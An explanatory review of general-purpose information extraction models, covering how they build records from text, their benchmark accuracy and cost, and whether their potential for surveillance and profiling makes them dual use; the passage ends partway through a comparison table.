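# Dual-use risk of general-purpose information extraction models: data mining, profiling and surveillance

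## What information extraction does and why it worries people

Information extraction automatically converts free text into structured records of entities (people, organisations, places, dates), the relations between them, and events. A search engine finds documents for the user to read, whereas an extraction system picks out the facts the user wants and puts them in a form that a database or spreadsheet can hold. Cunningham (1997), in *Information Extraction*, gave the example of someone who follows the share prices of companies with holdings in Bolivian raw materials. Search gives that person newspaper articles, while extraction fills the spreadsheet with company names and price movements.

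Each system works from a schema, a list of the types and fields to look for, often with descriptions. For most of the field's history, engineers built or trained a separate system for every schema. A general-purpose extraction model accepts a new schema at the time of use, so a hospital, an insurer and a recruitment firm can all use the same one. A police force that wants the names of protest organisers can use it too, and so can an employer who wants to know which staff belong to a union. People worry about this capacity for both beneficial and harmful use, which is known as dual use.

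### From a sentence to a record

Here is an invented sentence: "At Tuesday's clinic meeting, Dr Anna Keller said that three members of her union had caught measles." Its entities include a person (Keller), two organisations (the clinic and the union), a disease and a date. A relation connects two entities, and here Keller belongs to the union. To find that relation, a system must first work out that "her" refers to Keller, which is called coreference resolution. An event is an occurrence or a change of state, here the infection. *SPEED++* (Parekh, Kwan and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention that an event's trigger is the word that most clearly indicates it, here "caught". The event's arguments are its details, and each has a role, such as the disease or the number of people infected.

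Parekh and colleagues built a real schema for spotting epidemics in social media posts, with seven event types and 20 roles. Six of those roles belong to the "infect" event. Keller's sentence yields this record:

| Role | Value |
|---|---|
| Infected | members of her union |
| Disease | measles |
| Value (how many) | three |
| Place | (blank) |
| Time | (blank) |
| Information source | Dr Anna Keller |

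The outbreak's place and time fields stay blank because the sentence gives only the place and time of the meeting. A system that copied "clinic" into the place field would wrongly record an outbreak at the clinic from a remark made at a meeting.

An epidemiologist has good reason to want the last field, since a doctor's report carries more weight than a rumour, and Parekh and colleagues tell their annotators to accept sources as informal as "my brother". But the field also links a named doctor to a disclosure about her colleagues' health. The phrase that describes who fell ill also mentions the union, although nobody designed the schema to track union members.

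Records can also lose the qualifications in the original text. Cunningham gave a longer example of the technology working properly, a system for an imaginary analyst who tracks international drug dealing. The input is a short news report that New York police have arrested Frederick J. Thompson, the head of an import company, on smuggling charges, and that his lawyer denies he had any involvement. The output gathers Thompson's aliases, home district, profession and employer into one entry. It also contains a smuggling event with the status "on-trial" and lists Thompson and his company as "perpetrators". The news report mentions neither a trial nor a charge against the company. The output omits the lawyer's denial because it has no field for it.

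### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score an extraction system by comparing its output with records that human annotators drew from the same text. Suppose a batch of posts contains 20 reports of infection, and a system returns 16 records, of which 12 are correct. Precision, the share of the output that is correct, is 12/16, or 75%. Recall, the share of the true items that the system finds, is 12/20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

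F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean lies nearer the lower of its two inputs, so strong precision cannot make up for very poor recall, or the reverse.

Developers can trade one measure for the other. If the same system returned only its eight highest-confidence records, and all eight were right, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 40%, for an F1 of about 57%. A health agency that fears missing an outbreak would reject that setting, but a person wrongly listed as infected under the looser setting would prefer it. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a setting for a given use.

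### From hand-built templates to any schema

The field took shape around the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations originally meant for American intelligence agencies. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) still uses the test material from the fourth conference, in 1992: 1,700 English news articles on geopolitical conflict, with templates for six kinds of incident, including bombing, kidnapping and forced work stoppage. Developers at that time had to tailor systems to each new kind of text, subject and event. At the sixth conference, in 1995, they had one month to adapt to a new scenario, and the best system scored 56% on full event templates, against 81% for human annotators. Finding names was far easier, with scores of about 96%. With statistical and machine-learning methods, the field then moved towards extracting information from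 single sentences, which were simpler to annotate, and towards models trained for one fixed set of types. Recent models take type names, descriptions or whole annotation guidelines as part of their input. Large language models can follow written instructions, so they can attempt a schema "zero-shot", without any labelled examples.

### The argument for concern

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave an early account of the surveillance risk in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They included "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" among 21 risks, and gave the example of a user who asks a model to flag any text that criticises the government. They reasoned that sifting the data from mass surveillance had once required millions of human analysts, but a language model can supply an accurate text classifier after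 only a few samples. Such a classifier could find political dissent at scale, which would lower the cost of identifying dissenters. They added that people who expect surveillance tend to censor themselves, so the harm would extend to people who are never singled out.

Weidinger and colleagues had indirect evidence from content moderation, where language models proactively detected up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed. That figure covers only removed posts, so it doesn't show how much hate speech the models missed or how many innocent posts they flagged. Weidinger and colleagues therefore labelled the risk "anticipated" and called for further analysis of its likelihood. The peer-reviewed version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), kept that label, which it defined as covering risks not yet observed but likely enough to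 merit attention. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a survey of people who work on language technology, also names automated surveillance and the large-scale collection of users' data as harms.

Weidinger and colleagues wrote about classification, which attaches a label to a whole text. A classifier can mark Keller's sentence as being about illness. Extraction goes further, because it produces an entry for Keller that a user can join to other entries about her. The case against general-purpose extraction models therefore needs more steps than the 2021 statement contained. It has five premises:

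1. Extraction makes text about people searchable and linkable.
2. General-purpose models move to new schemas at little cost.
3. Low cost makes data mining (searching large collections of records for patterns, or for people who match a pattern) and profiling (assembling a record about one person from several sources) affordable for whole populations.
4. Organisations often undertake such uses without adequate justification.
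5. Restrictions on the release of models, or on their use, can change the outcome.

The first three premises concern what the technology can do and what it costs. They establish a danger only if the fourth is also true, since cheap extraction for well-justified public health work would be welcome. All four could be true and still not support any restriction, if restrictions had no effect.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, and developers concede it themselves. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) warns that extraction from personal text can make sensitive details easier to identify and aggregate. Extraction adds little to finding a single sentence like Keller's, which a keyword search for "measles" and "union" already turns up. It is more useful when a person appears under several names in thousands of documents, because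 it can file those names under one entity, as with "Thompson", "Fred" and "Frederick J. Thompson" in Cunningham's example.

The main technical dispute is over premise 2. Writing a new schema takes almost no effort, but as Wang and colleagues put it, supporting one "does not by itself ensure accurate extraction". On three collections of text containing personal information, their own model, CALON, averaged an F1 of 58.5 without having seen labelled examples from any of them, the best result among the six models they compared. Extracting events is harder. When they gave CALON the epidemic schema and posts about monkeypox, it scored 41.0 for finding and classifying the triggers and 22.1 for the arguments. Parekh and colleagues had trained a model on about 1,600 English sentences about COVID-19 labelled under the same schema, and it scored 62 and 45.1 on monkeypox posts. The two teams may have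 scored their systems slightly differently, but the labelled examples appear to help considerably.

Larger models do not remove the gap. On the 1992 news articles, Zubillaga and colleagues gave an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only the annotation guidelines. It scored 29.5, while their best system trained on labelled examples scored 42.5. On a Korean translation of the same task, GPT-5.5 scored only 7.6. (These figures are not comparable with the 56% from 1995, which came from a different task and scoring method.) Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *BCL*, gave one worked example per task to a small open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It scored 62.8 for names in news text and 0.28, close to zero, on a news dataset with 24 types of relation. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for names and personal details in English, but weak for the complex events and relations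 needed to record who did what to whom.

On premise 3, the models are clearly fast. CALON processed 120 sentences a second on one data-centre processor, or about ten million a day. Wang and colleagues measured this on questions about films with 12 types to extract, so longer posts and larger schemas would take more time. Parekh and colleagues, a university team, had already extracted details such as symptoms and supposed cures from six million tweets. They also ran their system over one day of tweets in 65 languages, and the number of events it found in each country correlated with reported COVID-19 cases at 0.73. In Chinese posts from December 2019, it picked up a warning by the 30th, three weeks before global tracking of infections began.

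Yet they caution that their system frequently produces false positives and is not ready for real-life use. An epidemic warning can tolerate many such errors because it depends on a sharp rise in the total, which a steady number of wrong records does not hide. A profile describes one person, so there is no total in which errors become insignificant. The success of large-scale monitoring is therefore good evidence that processing a population's posts is affordable, but much weaker evidence that the resulting records about individuals are reliable. Unreliable records can still cause harm. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2022 that a false inference about someone's sexual orientation can lead to discrimination if others believe it and act on it.

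Premise 4 is disputed for a different reason, because it combines a factual claim about how organisations behave with a judgement about what would justify that behaviour. Two people could agree on every detail of a deployment and still disagree about whether the police, a health ministry or an employer had sufficient grounds for it. Justifying the word "often" would also require a count of real deployments, and there is none in the early literature. Weidinger and colleagues called the surveillance they feared "illegitimate" without setting out a test of legitimacy.

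People who accept all the other premises still disagree about premise 5. The 2022 taxonomy recommended responsible release of access to models and monitoring of their use as a key way to reduce malicious use. That advice suits a model that runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer can see requests and refuse them. But much extraction research now uses models whose use nobody monitors. Wang and colleagues built CALON on a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Zubillaga and colleagues used larger open models from the Qwen and Llama families and published their code. A developer cannot monitor a copy that someone else has downloaded, so restriction of these models has to mean limiting future releases or making binding rules for the people who hold the data and use the results.

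## How one model takes on a new extraction task

The doubt about premise 2 concerns accuracy. A new schema is easy to write, but the records extracted with it range from good to nearly useless. Much of this variation comes from how the models are designed.

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) explained in *GoLLIE* that developers of conventional models had to label text afresh for every new schema because almost nothing carried over from one application to another. Even the meaning of "person" varies between datasets. Annotators marked pronouns as people in the widely used ACE05 dataset but not in CoNLL 2003, so "her" in the sentence about Dr Keller would count as a person only under ACE05's rules.

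Developers have built general-purpose models either as encoders, which score pieces of the text against each requested type, or as generative models, which write out the extracted record.

### Encoders score pieces of text

An encoder converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the word means in its context. It writes no text of its own. Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues (2025), in *GLiNER2*, presented a small encoder of this kind, with 205 million parameters, that finds names, fills structured records and classifies whole texts. Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues (2026), in *GLiNER-Relex*, extended the same family of models to relations, and their procedure is the easiest to follow:

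1. The requested entity types, the requested relation types and the text enter the encoder as one sequence, with a marker before each type name. The encoder processes them together, so the vector for each word reflects the request, and the vector at each marker comes to represent the type that follows it.
2. The system treats every run of up to 12 words as a candidate, or span, and builds a vector for each. The 17-word sentence about Dr Keller has 138 such spans.
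3. It compares each span's vector with each entity type's vector by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A high total means a good match, and the system keeps the spans that pass a threshold.
4. It pairs each entity it has kept with every other, in both orders, and compares the pairs with the relation types in the same way.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of entities. Five entities make 20 ordered pairs, and 24 entities make 552. Stepanov and colleagues report that precision falls in passages with many names, because more pairs give the model more chances to return a false relation.

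CALON, the model from Wang and colleagues, uses a more careful rule for deciding what to keep. For each span it computes a score, z, for every requested type and for one extra class that stands for "nothing here". It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(type) = exp(z of that type) / sum of exp(z) over all requested types and "nothing"

CALON extracts the span if 1 − p(nothing) reaches a threshold, and assigns it the requested type with the highest probability. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for entities at 0.88.

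Suppose a user requests four types: person, affiliation, meeting attended and health condition. For the span "clinic meeting", invented but plausible probabilities might be 0.60 for meeting, 0.31 for affiliation (a clinic is also an employer), 0.01 each for person and health condition, and 0.07 for none of these. The four requested types total 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.88, so CALON extracts the phrase and labels it a meeting. A rule that compared only the highest probability with the threshold would wrongly reject the phrase. When Wang and colleagues scored each type independently instead of jointly, average F1 on 15 entity tests fell from 61.5 to 53.4.

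CALON extracts events in two passes. The first identifies triggers, such as "caught", and the second identifies arguments that fit the event types found in the first. If the first pass misses an event, the second cannot recover its arguments, even if the text states them plainly.

### Generative models write the record

UIE (2022) put entities, relations and events into a single format that a model could generate as text. InstructUIE (2023) used written instructions and an 11-billion-parameter model. Sainz and colleagues point out that its instructions named the types without defining them, so the model must infer what an unusual label covers.

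GoLLIE, a model built by Sainz and colleagues, receives the schema as Python code. Each type is a class with a definition beneath its name and a comment listing a few examples, such as "Java" and "Python" for programming languages. The text to be searched follows, and the model continues the code with a list of records that a computer can load directly. During training, Sainz and colleagues shuffled the types, deleted some at random and sometimes replaced a type's name with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model would learn to use the definitions.

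Current large language models (LLMs) can follow a schema without this special training. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes the commercial form of the task. The user supplies a document and a schema that gives each field a name, a data type and a plain-language description. The system returns the values and leaves a field empty if the document does not contain the value.

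CALON can return only words that occur in the text, but it links two entities only if they occur in the same input, which holds at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). An LLM can take in a much longer document and combine facts from different pages, but it can also invent an entity or alter the wording of a real one. When building a record about one person, an encoder such as CALON therefore tends to produce fragments that someone must join up, while an LLM can produce a complete entry that includes details that are not in the source text.

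### The same sentence under a second schema

The epidemic schema turned the sentence about Dr Keller into an outbreak record, in which she appeared only as the source. An employer or a police analyst could submit the same sentence with a different request: for each person, give the affiliation, any meeting attended and any health condition. A correct answer would be:

| Person | Affiliation | Meeting attended | Health condition |
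|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Anna Keller | her union | Tuesday's clinic meeting | (blank) |
| three members of her union | her union | (blank) | measles |

A user can give the model a new extraction task by changing only the request, without labelling examples or retraining the model. In GLiNER2, the change is a few lines, each giving a field's name, whether it takes one value or several, and a short description. GLiNER2 can also classify the whole text in the same pass, so a user could add a label for criticism of the government, a use that Weidinger and colleagues feared.

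The blanks are harder to get right than the filled cells. "Measles" is the only health condition in the sentence and Dr Keller is the only person named, so an inaccurate system would link the two. It might also list the clinic as her employer, though that isn't stated. To avoid the first mistake, an encoder has to reject the pair "Keller" and "measles" while accepting "three members" and "measles". A model may be very good at finding names and diseases and still fail at this, which is why relation scores matter so much for any use that concerns individuals.

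### What a new schema used to cost and what it costs now

Labelled data was once the largest expense. Parekh and colleagues needed about 1,600 labelled English sentences for their epidemic model, and richer schemas take far longer. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Zhang and colleagues' of the same name, reports that people took eight hours to fill in the schema for one company filing with 369 fields by hand, and about 40 minutes for one résumé. A general-purpose model needs none of this labour before it produces its first record.

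Users also need less technical skill. The system in *Instruct and Extract* (Jiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) is designed for people with no training in the field, who type a request such as "Extract position and salary from job postings" and receive a table. They can also give an open-ended instruction, as in 36 of the paper's 150 test requests, and leave the model to choose column headings that suit the text.

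Users still need skill in defining what to extract, and good definitions make a large difference. Across 17 zero-shot tests, GoLLIE averaged 55.3 with definitions and sample mentions, against 42.3 for a version trained without them. For the label "task" in text about AI research, the score rose from 2.7 to 63.9. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect for relations. With the entities supplied, CALON averaged 45.4 with a description of each relation and 29.1 with only its name. Zhang and colleagues had to reword some of their field descriptions repeatedly, adding aliases, hints about location and warnings about lookalike fields, until several systems agreed on the answer. This work takes more knowledge of the subject than of machine learning, so an investigator who knows how a protest movement refers to its organisers may be better at it than an engineer.

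Hardware needs vary with the model. GLiNER2 runs on an ordinary processor, where it sorted a text into one of 20 classes in 163 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, accessed over the internet, took 425 milliseconds. CALON used at most 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Wang and colleagues trained it on 32 data-centre processors, but later users don't have to repeat that training.

Extraction can run faster than the ten million sentences a day that CALON can reach on one processor. GoLLIE, a much larger generative model, managed only 10.8 sentences a second in the same test, but it reached 238 a second, twice CALON's rate, when Wang and colleagues ran it with software designed to serve many requests at once. Slowness is therefore a weak safeguard even when a user prefers a generative model. Commercial LLMs that reason before they answer are slower. Stepanov and colleagues gave their own model, GLiNER-Relex,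 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same 50 web documents, with six entity types and 50 relation types to find. GLiNER-Relex took 0.9 seconds per document on a modest graphics processor, and GPT-5-mini took 64 seconds. A user can send an LLM many requests in parallel, so the gap affects the bill more than the waiting time.

Licences rarely prevent people from using these models for a new task. GLiNER2 and the Qwen3 model on which CALON is built both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Zaratiana and colleagues present local use as a privacy benefit, since a hospital or bank can process its records without sending them to an outside company. Local use also prevents outside companies from learning what the user is looking for.

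### How accurate a small encoder is

Wang and colleagues tested CALON on 40 benchmarks without training it on labelled examples from any of them. The table gives its F1 scores on the benchmarks most relevant to concerns about profiling. For relations and events, CALON had to find everything itself.

| What CALON had to find | Text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Names and terms | Encyclopaedia articles on five subjects | 67.8 |
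| Personal details | Forms and messages | 68.8 |
| Personal details | Legal documents | 53.2 |
| Personal details | Medical documents | 53.5 |
| Relations | News and encyclopaedia text in six areas | 36.0 |
| Event triggers | Seven datasets | 28.9 |
| Event arguments | The same seven datasets | 11.5 |
| Event triggers | Emails | 9.3 |
| Event arguments | Emails | 2.2 |

Scores fall as the record becomes more complex, partly because more parts have to be right. An event argument, for example, counts as correct only if the trigger, the type of event, the words of the argument and its role are all correct. The effect is clearest in the emails, where CALON's score for arguments rose from 2.2 to 23.9 when Wang and colleagues gave it the locations of the triggers. Much of the failure therefore came from not recognising that an event had occurred.

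The scoring is also strict. A system that returns "Anna Keller" where the annotators marked "Dr Anna Keller" gets no credit, although the difference would hardly matter to an investigator. The scores for names and personal details therefore probably understate CALON's practical value. Even allowing for this, a score of 2.2 means that an employer who ran CALON over staff emails to work out who had asked whom to do what would get very little from it.

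The results may also overstate CALON's ability because the name of every entity type in the tests occurs somewhere in its training data. The tests therefore show that CALON can handle new kinds of text and new definitions, but not that it can handle types absent from its training data. Wang and colleagues found almost no link between how common a type was in training and how well CALON did on it, but their "rare" group included types with up to 13,400 mentions. GoLLIE provides better evidence. Sainz and colleagues separated labels that GoLLIE had seen in training from those it had not, and it scored only slightly lower on the unseen ones.

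GoLLIE's earlier training can also override a new request. The training data labelled political parties as organisations. When Sainz and colleagues asked for "political party" as a separate type, the model often still labelled parties as "organisation", and it scored 34.9 on the new label despite a clear definition. A user who wants to sort people by party would run into this problem.

Users cannot easily filter out the bad records, because the models' confidence is unreliable. After correcting for a known bias, Wang and colleagues found that CALON's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.23 for entities and 0.39 for event arguments. The gap would be 0.23 if, for example, extractions marked 90% certain were right 67% of the time. The harm from such errors also depends on how rare the target is in the population searched.

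None of these scores is a good basis for lasting reassurance. GLiNER2, released a little over a year before CALON, scored 10.1 on the relation tests where CALON scored 36.0. Part of the gap may be due to training data, as one of GLiNER2's maintainers has said that fewer than 5% of its training examples included relations. If so, developers can raise a low score simply by adding training data for the task.

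### How accurate LLMs are on documents

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including fund reports, insurance claims and tax forms, using 67 schemas. They work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, and their test ranked its most expensive version first. The table compares this product with four general models. Two of the models worked as coding agents, so they could open files, write programs and check their own output.

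| System | F1, all documents | F1, up to 10 pages | F1, over 50 pages | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 8.1¢ |
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 27.8¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 16.2¢ |
| Qwen3.6 35B (open-weight) | 87.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 | no listed price |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 | 1¢ or less |

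The vendor's interest is a reason for caution about the top row, but less so about the others, because the company gains nothing from a high score for GPT-5.5 or a competitor's free model. On short documents, the open-weight Qwen model came within three points of GPT-5.5, so a user who chooses it to avoid a provider's monitoring loses little accuracy there. Long documents are harder for models that answer in one go. These models mostly read the values correctly but stopped early and left out whole records.

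At these prices, a million pages would cost about $278,000 with GPT-5.5 and at most $10,000 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A government could afford either sum, but a private investigator or a small employer could afford to look into more people with the cheaper model. These prices and models are from 1 July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

The scores in this table are far higher than CALON's but not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues give credit for a field that a system correctly leaves blank and CALON's F1 does not. Business forms also tend to print a label such as "policy number" right beside the value, while news reports and private messages have no such labels. GPT-5.5 scored 93.6 here but only 29.5 on Zubillaga and colleagues' news articles about conflict. The size of the drop is uncertain because the tests differ in scoring and in the tools they allowed. Still,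 the news task is closer to what a political surveillance unit would want, and the business scores are a poor guide to performance on it.

Even on business documents, a complicated schema can keep a model from producing valid output. In February 2026, Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 documents. None produced a valid record for the schema with 369 fields. Some outputs broke off or contained a stray comma, and some models returned nothing. Where the output was valid, 72.9% of fields were correct, though the valid cases were probably the easier ones. Providers offer a mode that blocks any token that would break the schema. Using it lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, because providers rejected complicated schemas outright. Every provider rejected the résumé schema.

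Those failures are more relevant to very large forms than to profiling. A 20-field profile is well within what the models could produce, and a user can split a large schema into several small ones.

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, come closest to testing LLMs on profiles. They work for Cleanlab, a company that sells a tool for detecting such errors. They asked five LLMs to find 56 kinds of personal information, including age, street and credit card details. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but it got every field right in only 46% of the documents. Both figures are accurate, and they suit different arguments. With 56 fields, an error rate of 2.1% works out at about 1.2 wrong fields per document:

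56 × 0.021 ≈ 1.2

Many of the correct fields must be ones the model rightly left blank, since few documents contain all 56 kinds of detail. A marketing firm could tolerate one wrong field per person, but that error would be unacceptable to someone whose record gave police the wrong address for an arrest.

### Larger models, examples and machine-made labels

Defenders of premise 2 can answer that the gap between accepting a schema and filling it in accurately is temporary, because larger models and a few examples will narrow it.

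Size alone has helped less than one might expect. When Sainz and colleagues enlarged GoLLIE from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, its average score rose from 55.3 to 57.2. The smallest GoLLIE scored 67.8 on text about music and 57.2 on text about politics, while GPT-3.5, a far larger model, had scored only around 20 on each when other researchers gave it definitions. In Zaratiana and colleagues' tests on names, GPT-4o averaged 59.9 and GLiNER2, a tiny fraction of its size, averaged 59.0. For relations, Stepanov and colleagues reported an average of 25.6 for their own small model and 22.1 for GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini scored higher on two of the four datasets.

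Most of those comparisons involve older or smaller LLMs, so they don't show what the best current ones can do. Results on the business documents suggest that how a model works may matter more than its size. On tables with more than a thousand rows, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.5, while Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, scored 87.8. The agent could go through the table in stages and check for missing rows. The same approach would also help someone search years of a person's correspondence, at a cost of many cents per page.

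Examples help more reliably, but how much depends on their number and kind. The sample mentions in GoLLIE's schemas, which take a minute to write, added about five points. Liu and colleagues gave their small model a single worked example, but it still did poorly on relations. Fully training Parekh and colleagues' model on the epidemic sentences gave it roughly twice CALON's score for event arguments. Labelling data is therefore still the surest way to close the gap, although general-purpose models were supposed to make it unnecessary.

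However, LLMs can now do much of that labelling, which is the strongest reason to expect the gap to close. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiNER2 on about 254,000 texts labelled by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote nearly half of those texts, including emails, text messages and social media posts. Stepanov and colleagues had an open-weight model label about a million sentences. Wang and colleagues had up to five models label the same text and kept the labels that a majority agreed on. Anyone with their own schema could similarly pay for an LLM to label a few thousand messages, train a small model on the result, and run it on millions more at little cost. Wang and colleagues caution that voting reduces the errors that the labelling models share but cannot eliminate them. If the LLM is poor at recognising events in emails, a small model trained on its labels will be too.

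Premise 2 therefore holds fully for the cost of trying a new schema. It is weaker on accuracy for relations and events, which depends on effort, but a determined organisation can supply that effort more cheaply each year. None of these teams tested a current frontier model on relations or events in private messages, so accuracy in the use that critics fear most must largely be inferred.

Checking whether a model works on a particular collection of text still takes almost as much work as before. Somebody has to read a sample and fill in the records by hand, as Ferguson and colleagues' annotators did at eight hours per filing. A hospital that plans to rely on the output has reason to do this, but an organisation that wants a list of suspects can skip the check and still get a list. It then can't tell from the list whether the accuracy is closer to CALON's 68.8 on forms and messages or its 2.2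 on emails.

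## What dual use means and whether extraction fits it

"Dual use" has several definitions, and whether a general-purpose extraction model counts as dual use depends on which one is applied. The label seems obvious because a hospital and a police force can run identical copies of the model. The choice of definition affects policy, because a rule based on one definition can miss the uses that people fear most.

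### Three definitions

Export law divides uses into civilian and military. The European Union's definition, which Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and her co-authors quote in *Thorny Roses*, covers goods, software and technology with both kinds of use. An official can often apply this test without judging whether a use is good or bad. The test suits a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles better than it suits surveillance, because an employer looking for union members and a police force looking for protest organisers are both civilian users.

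In the life sciences, the contrast is instead between beneficial and harmful uses. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), a paper about testing policies on simulated people, uses this contrast and traces the dual-use dilemma to nuclear and life-science research. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) recount the case of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who found a way to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Such work can help health authorities prepare for a pandemic, but it might also help somebody start one. The Dutch government objected to publication and made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it later granted.

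This definition can cover the employer and the police, but only once someone has decided that what they do is harmful. Almost everyone agrees that a man-made pandemic would be harmful, but there is no such agreement about police officers reading public posts.

Kaffee and colleagues define dual use in language technology by intent, as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts" (code, data and models) whose developers meant no harm. They single out harm to marginalised groups. They focus on "violence" rather than "sanction", which is harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a government penalty for breaking a rule.

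That last distinction is hard to apply to surveillance. A government that jails its critics under a law against criticism will regard the punishment as justified. Under a literal reading of the definition, the jailing counts as a sanction, so using an extraction model to find those critics might not qualify as dual use. Kaffee and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their checklist for researchers includes a question about surveillance by companies and governments. But the gap could exclude the danger that Weidinger and colleagues described, a state searching for dissent.

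### Accident, bias and intended harm

Extraction systems can also harm people in ways that are not dual use. Suppose a hospital's system reads the sentence about Dr Keller and wrongly records that she has measles. Nobody intended harm or misused the system, so the harm is an accident. If the system made such mistakes more often for one ethnic group, the problem would be bias. *On Event Individuation for Document-Level Information Extraction* (2022) raises the possibility of bias in models trained on the news articles from the 1992 Message Understanding Conference, which describe violence in nine Latin American countries. Such models may learn stereotypes about the people who live there.

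A system can also do harm while working as its makers intended. Leins and colleagues examined a 2019 paper whose model predicted charges and prison terms from Chinese court records. The researchers had removed the defendants' first names but left surnames and places, so some defendants remained identifiable. But Leins and colleagues saw the model's primary use as the main issue, because decisions about a person's freedom arguably need more consideration than an algorithm can give. Kaffee and colleagues likewise do not count tools that predict reoffending as dual use, because the harm comes from their primary use.

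Distinguishing these problems is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Better accuracy prevents accidents, but it also gives a secret police force a more reliable list of dissidents. Keeping a sentencing tool away from malicious users does not protect a defendant whose judge relies on it in good faith.

### What researchers fear and what they do about it

Kaffee and colleagues drew partly on an anonymous online survey of people in language technology, run from April to June 2022. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed it, and most of those 48 lived in Europe or North America. People who already worried about misuse were probably more likely to finish.

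Of the 48 respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. They frequently named deliberate manipulation, the oppression of marginalised groups, and surveillance by governments or companies as harms. For information extraction, they listed surveillance and censorship.

Yet the survey's respondents did not consider extraction especially dangerous. They rated the tasks they worked on from 1 to 5 for vulnerability to misuse, and extraction averaged 2.8, the second-lowest score among 11 areas. That average may rest on as few as three answers. The survey also closed before GoLLIE and GLiNER2 appeared, so respondents may have been thinking of older systems built for a single schema.

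Kaffee and colleagues asked respondents what they did to prevent misuse. The most common answer was nothing (31.8%). Another 22.7% said they chose tasks they thought were hard to misuse, and one hoped that "niche tasks" could not be generalised into something harmful. General-purpose extraction undermines that strategy, because a researcher who works only on chemical names may produce a better method for following any schema, which other people can use to extract information about union members. Other respondents wrote about ethics and limitations in their papers or restricted access to their work. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

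The sample is far too small to give reliable percentages for the field, but it shows that people who can name surveillance as a risk of their own work may still have no method for dealing with it.

### Redaction, outbreaks and human rights

Redaction is a hard case because the protective use and the harmful use start with the same step. A program must find the names, addresses and diagnoses in a document before it can black them out. A text model such as CALON returns each detail with its type, and the user can then delete the details or save them to a database.

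A mediocre extraction model is more useful for gathering personal details than for protecting them, because missed names matter more in redaction than in collection. A model with 60% recall gives a collector 60 of every 100 names, but if it is used for redaction, it leaves the other 40 visible.

Zhao (2026), in *WebPII*, built a tool that redacts personal details in screenshots of shopping websites. AI agents that operate a computer send such screenshots to outside servers. Zhao labelled personal details in 44,865 artificial images, and included order numbers and delivery dates because they can identify a person even without a name. The smaller of two detectors trained on these images takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and it can mark a form field before the user has finished typing.

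Someone who wanted to spy on shoppers would value the same speed and coverage. Zhao concedes that surveillance is a theoretical misuse, but replies that people with that aim can already extract personal details with existing models and text-recognition software. This reply is fairly strong for the detector, which only draws boxes around text and images and does not distinguish an address from a product description. A spy would need other software to read their contents. The reply is weaker for text extractors, which return the words themselves.

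Outbreak monitoring and protest monitoring both need a system that finds an event, its place and the people involved. In *Massively Multi-Lingual Event Understanding*, Jenkins, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) presented a system that learned from English examples alone and can search for events in 100 languages. Their sample searches include cholera outbreaks in Iran, arrests and protests in Iraq, and "anti-inflation protests in Vietnam". One of their two demonstration collections holds about 55,000 messages from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers warn that a person the system lists as an agent of corruption may not be corrupt, but they do not discuss what someone might do with a correct list of protesters.

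The two tasks still differ, because a health agency can count cases by district without names, whereas police who want to question organisers need them. The agency could therefore remove the names, the most dangerous part of the output, with little loss to its work, but few technical barriers would stop a later government from restoring them.

Human-rights investigators and secret police may want the same posts, and names matter to both. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that surveillance is not inherently harmful and that people have defended facial recognition as a way to identify fallen soldiers and document war crimes. The 1992 extraction schema for terrorism reports had a field for "state-sponsored violence", which annotators used when the perpetrator belonged to the government, the army or the police. An investigator could use that field to collect evidence against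 a regime, while the regime could use the fields for perpetrators and places to look for its armed opponents.

*On Event Individuation* reports that researchers now usually score only six of the schema's original 24 fields, and state-sponsored violence is not among those six. GPT-5.5's low score on those articles therefore does not directly measure how well it would serve the human-rights investigator.

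The definitions classify these cases differently:

| Use | Civilian and military | Beneficial and harmful | Malicious reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
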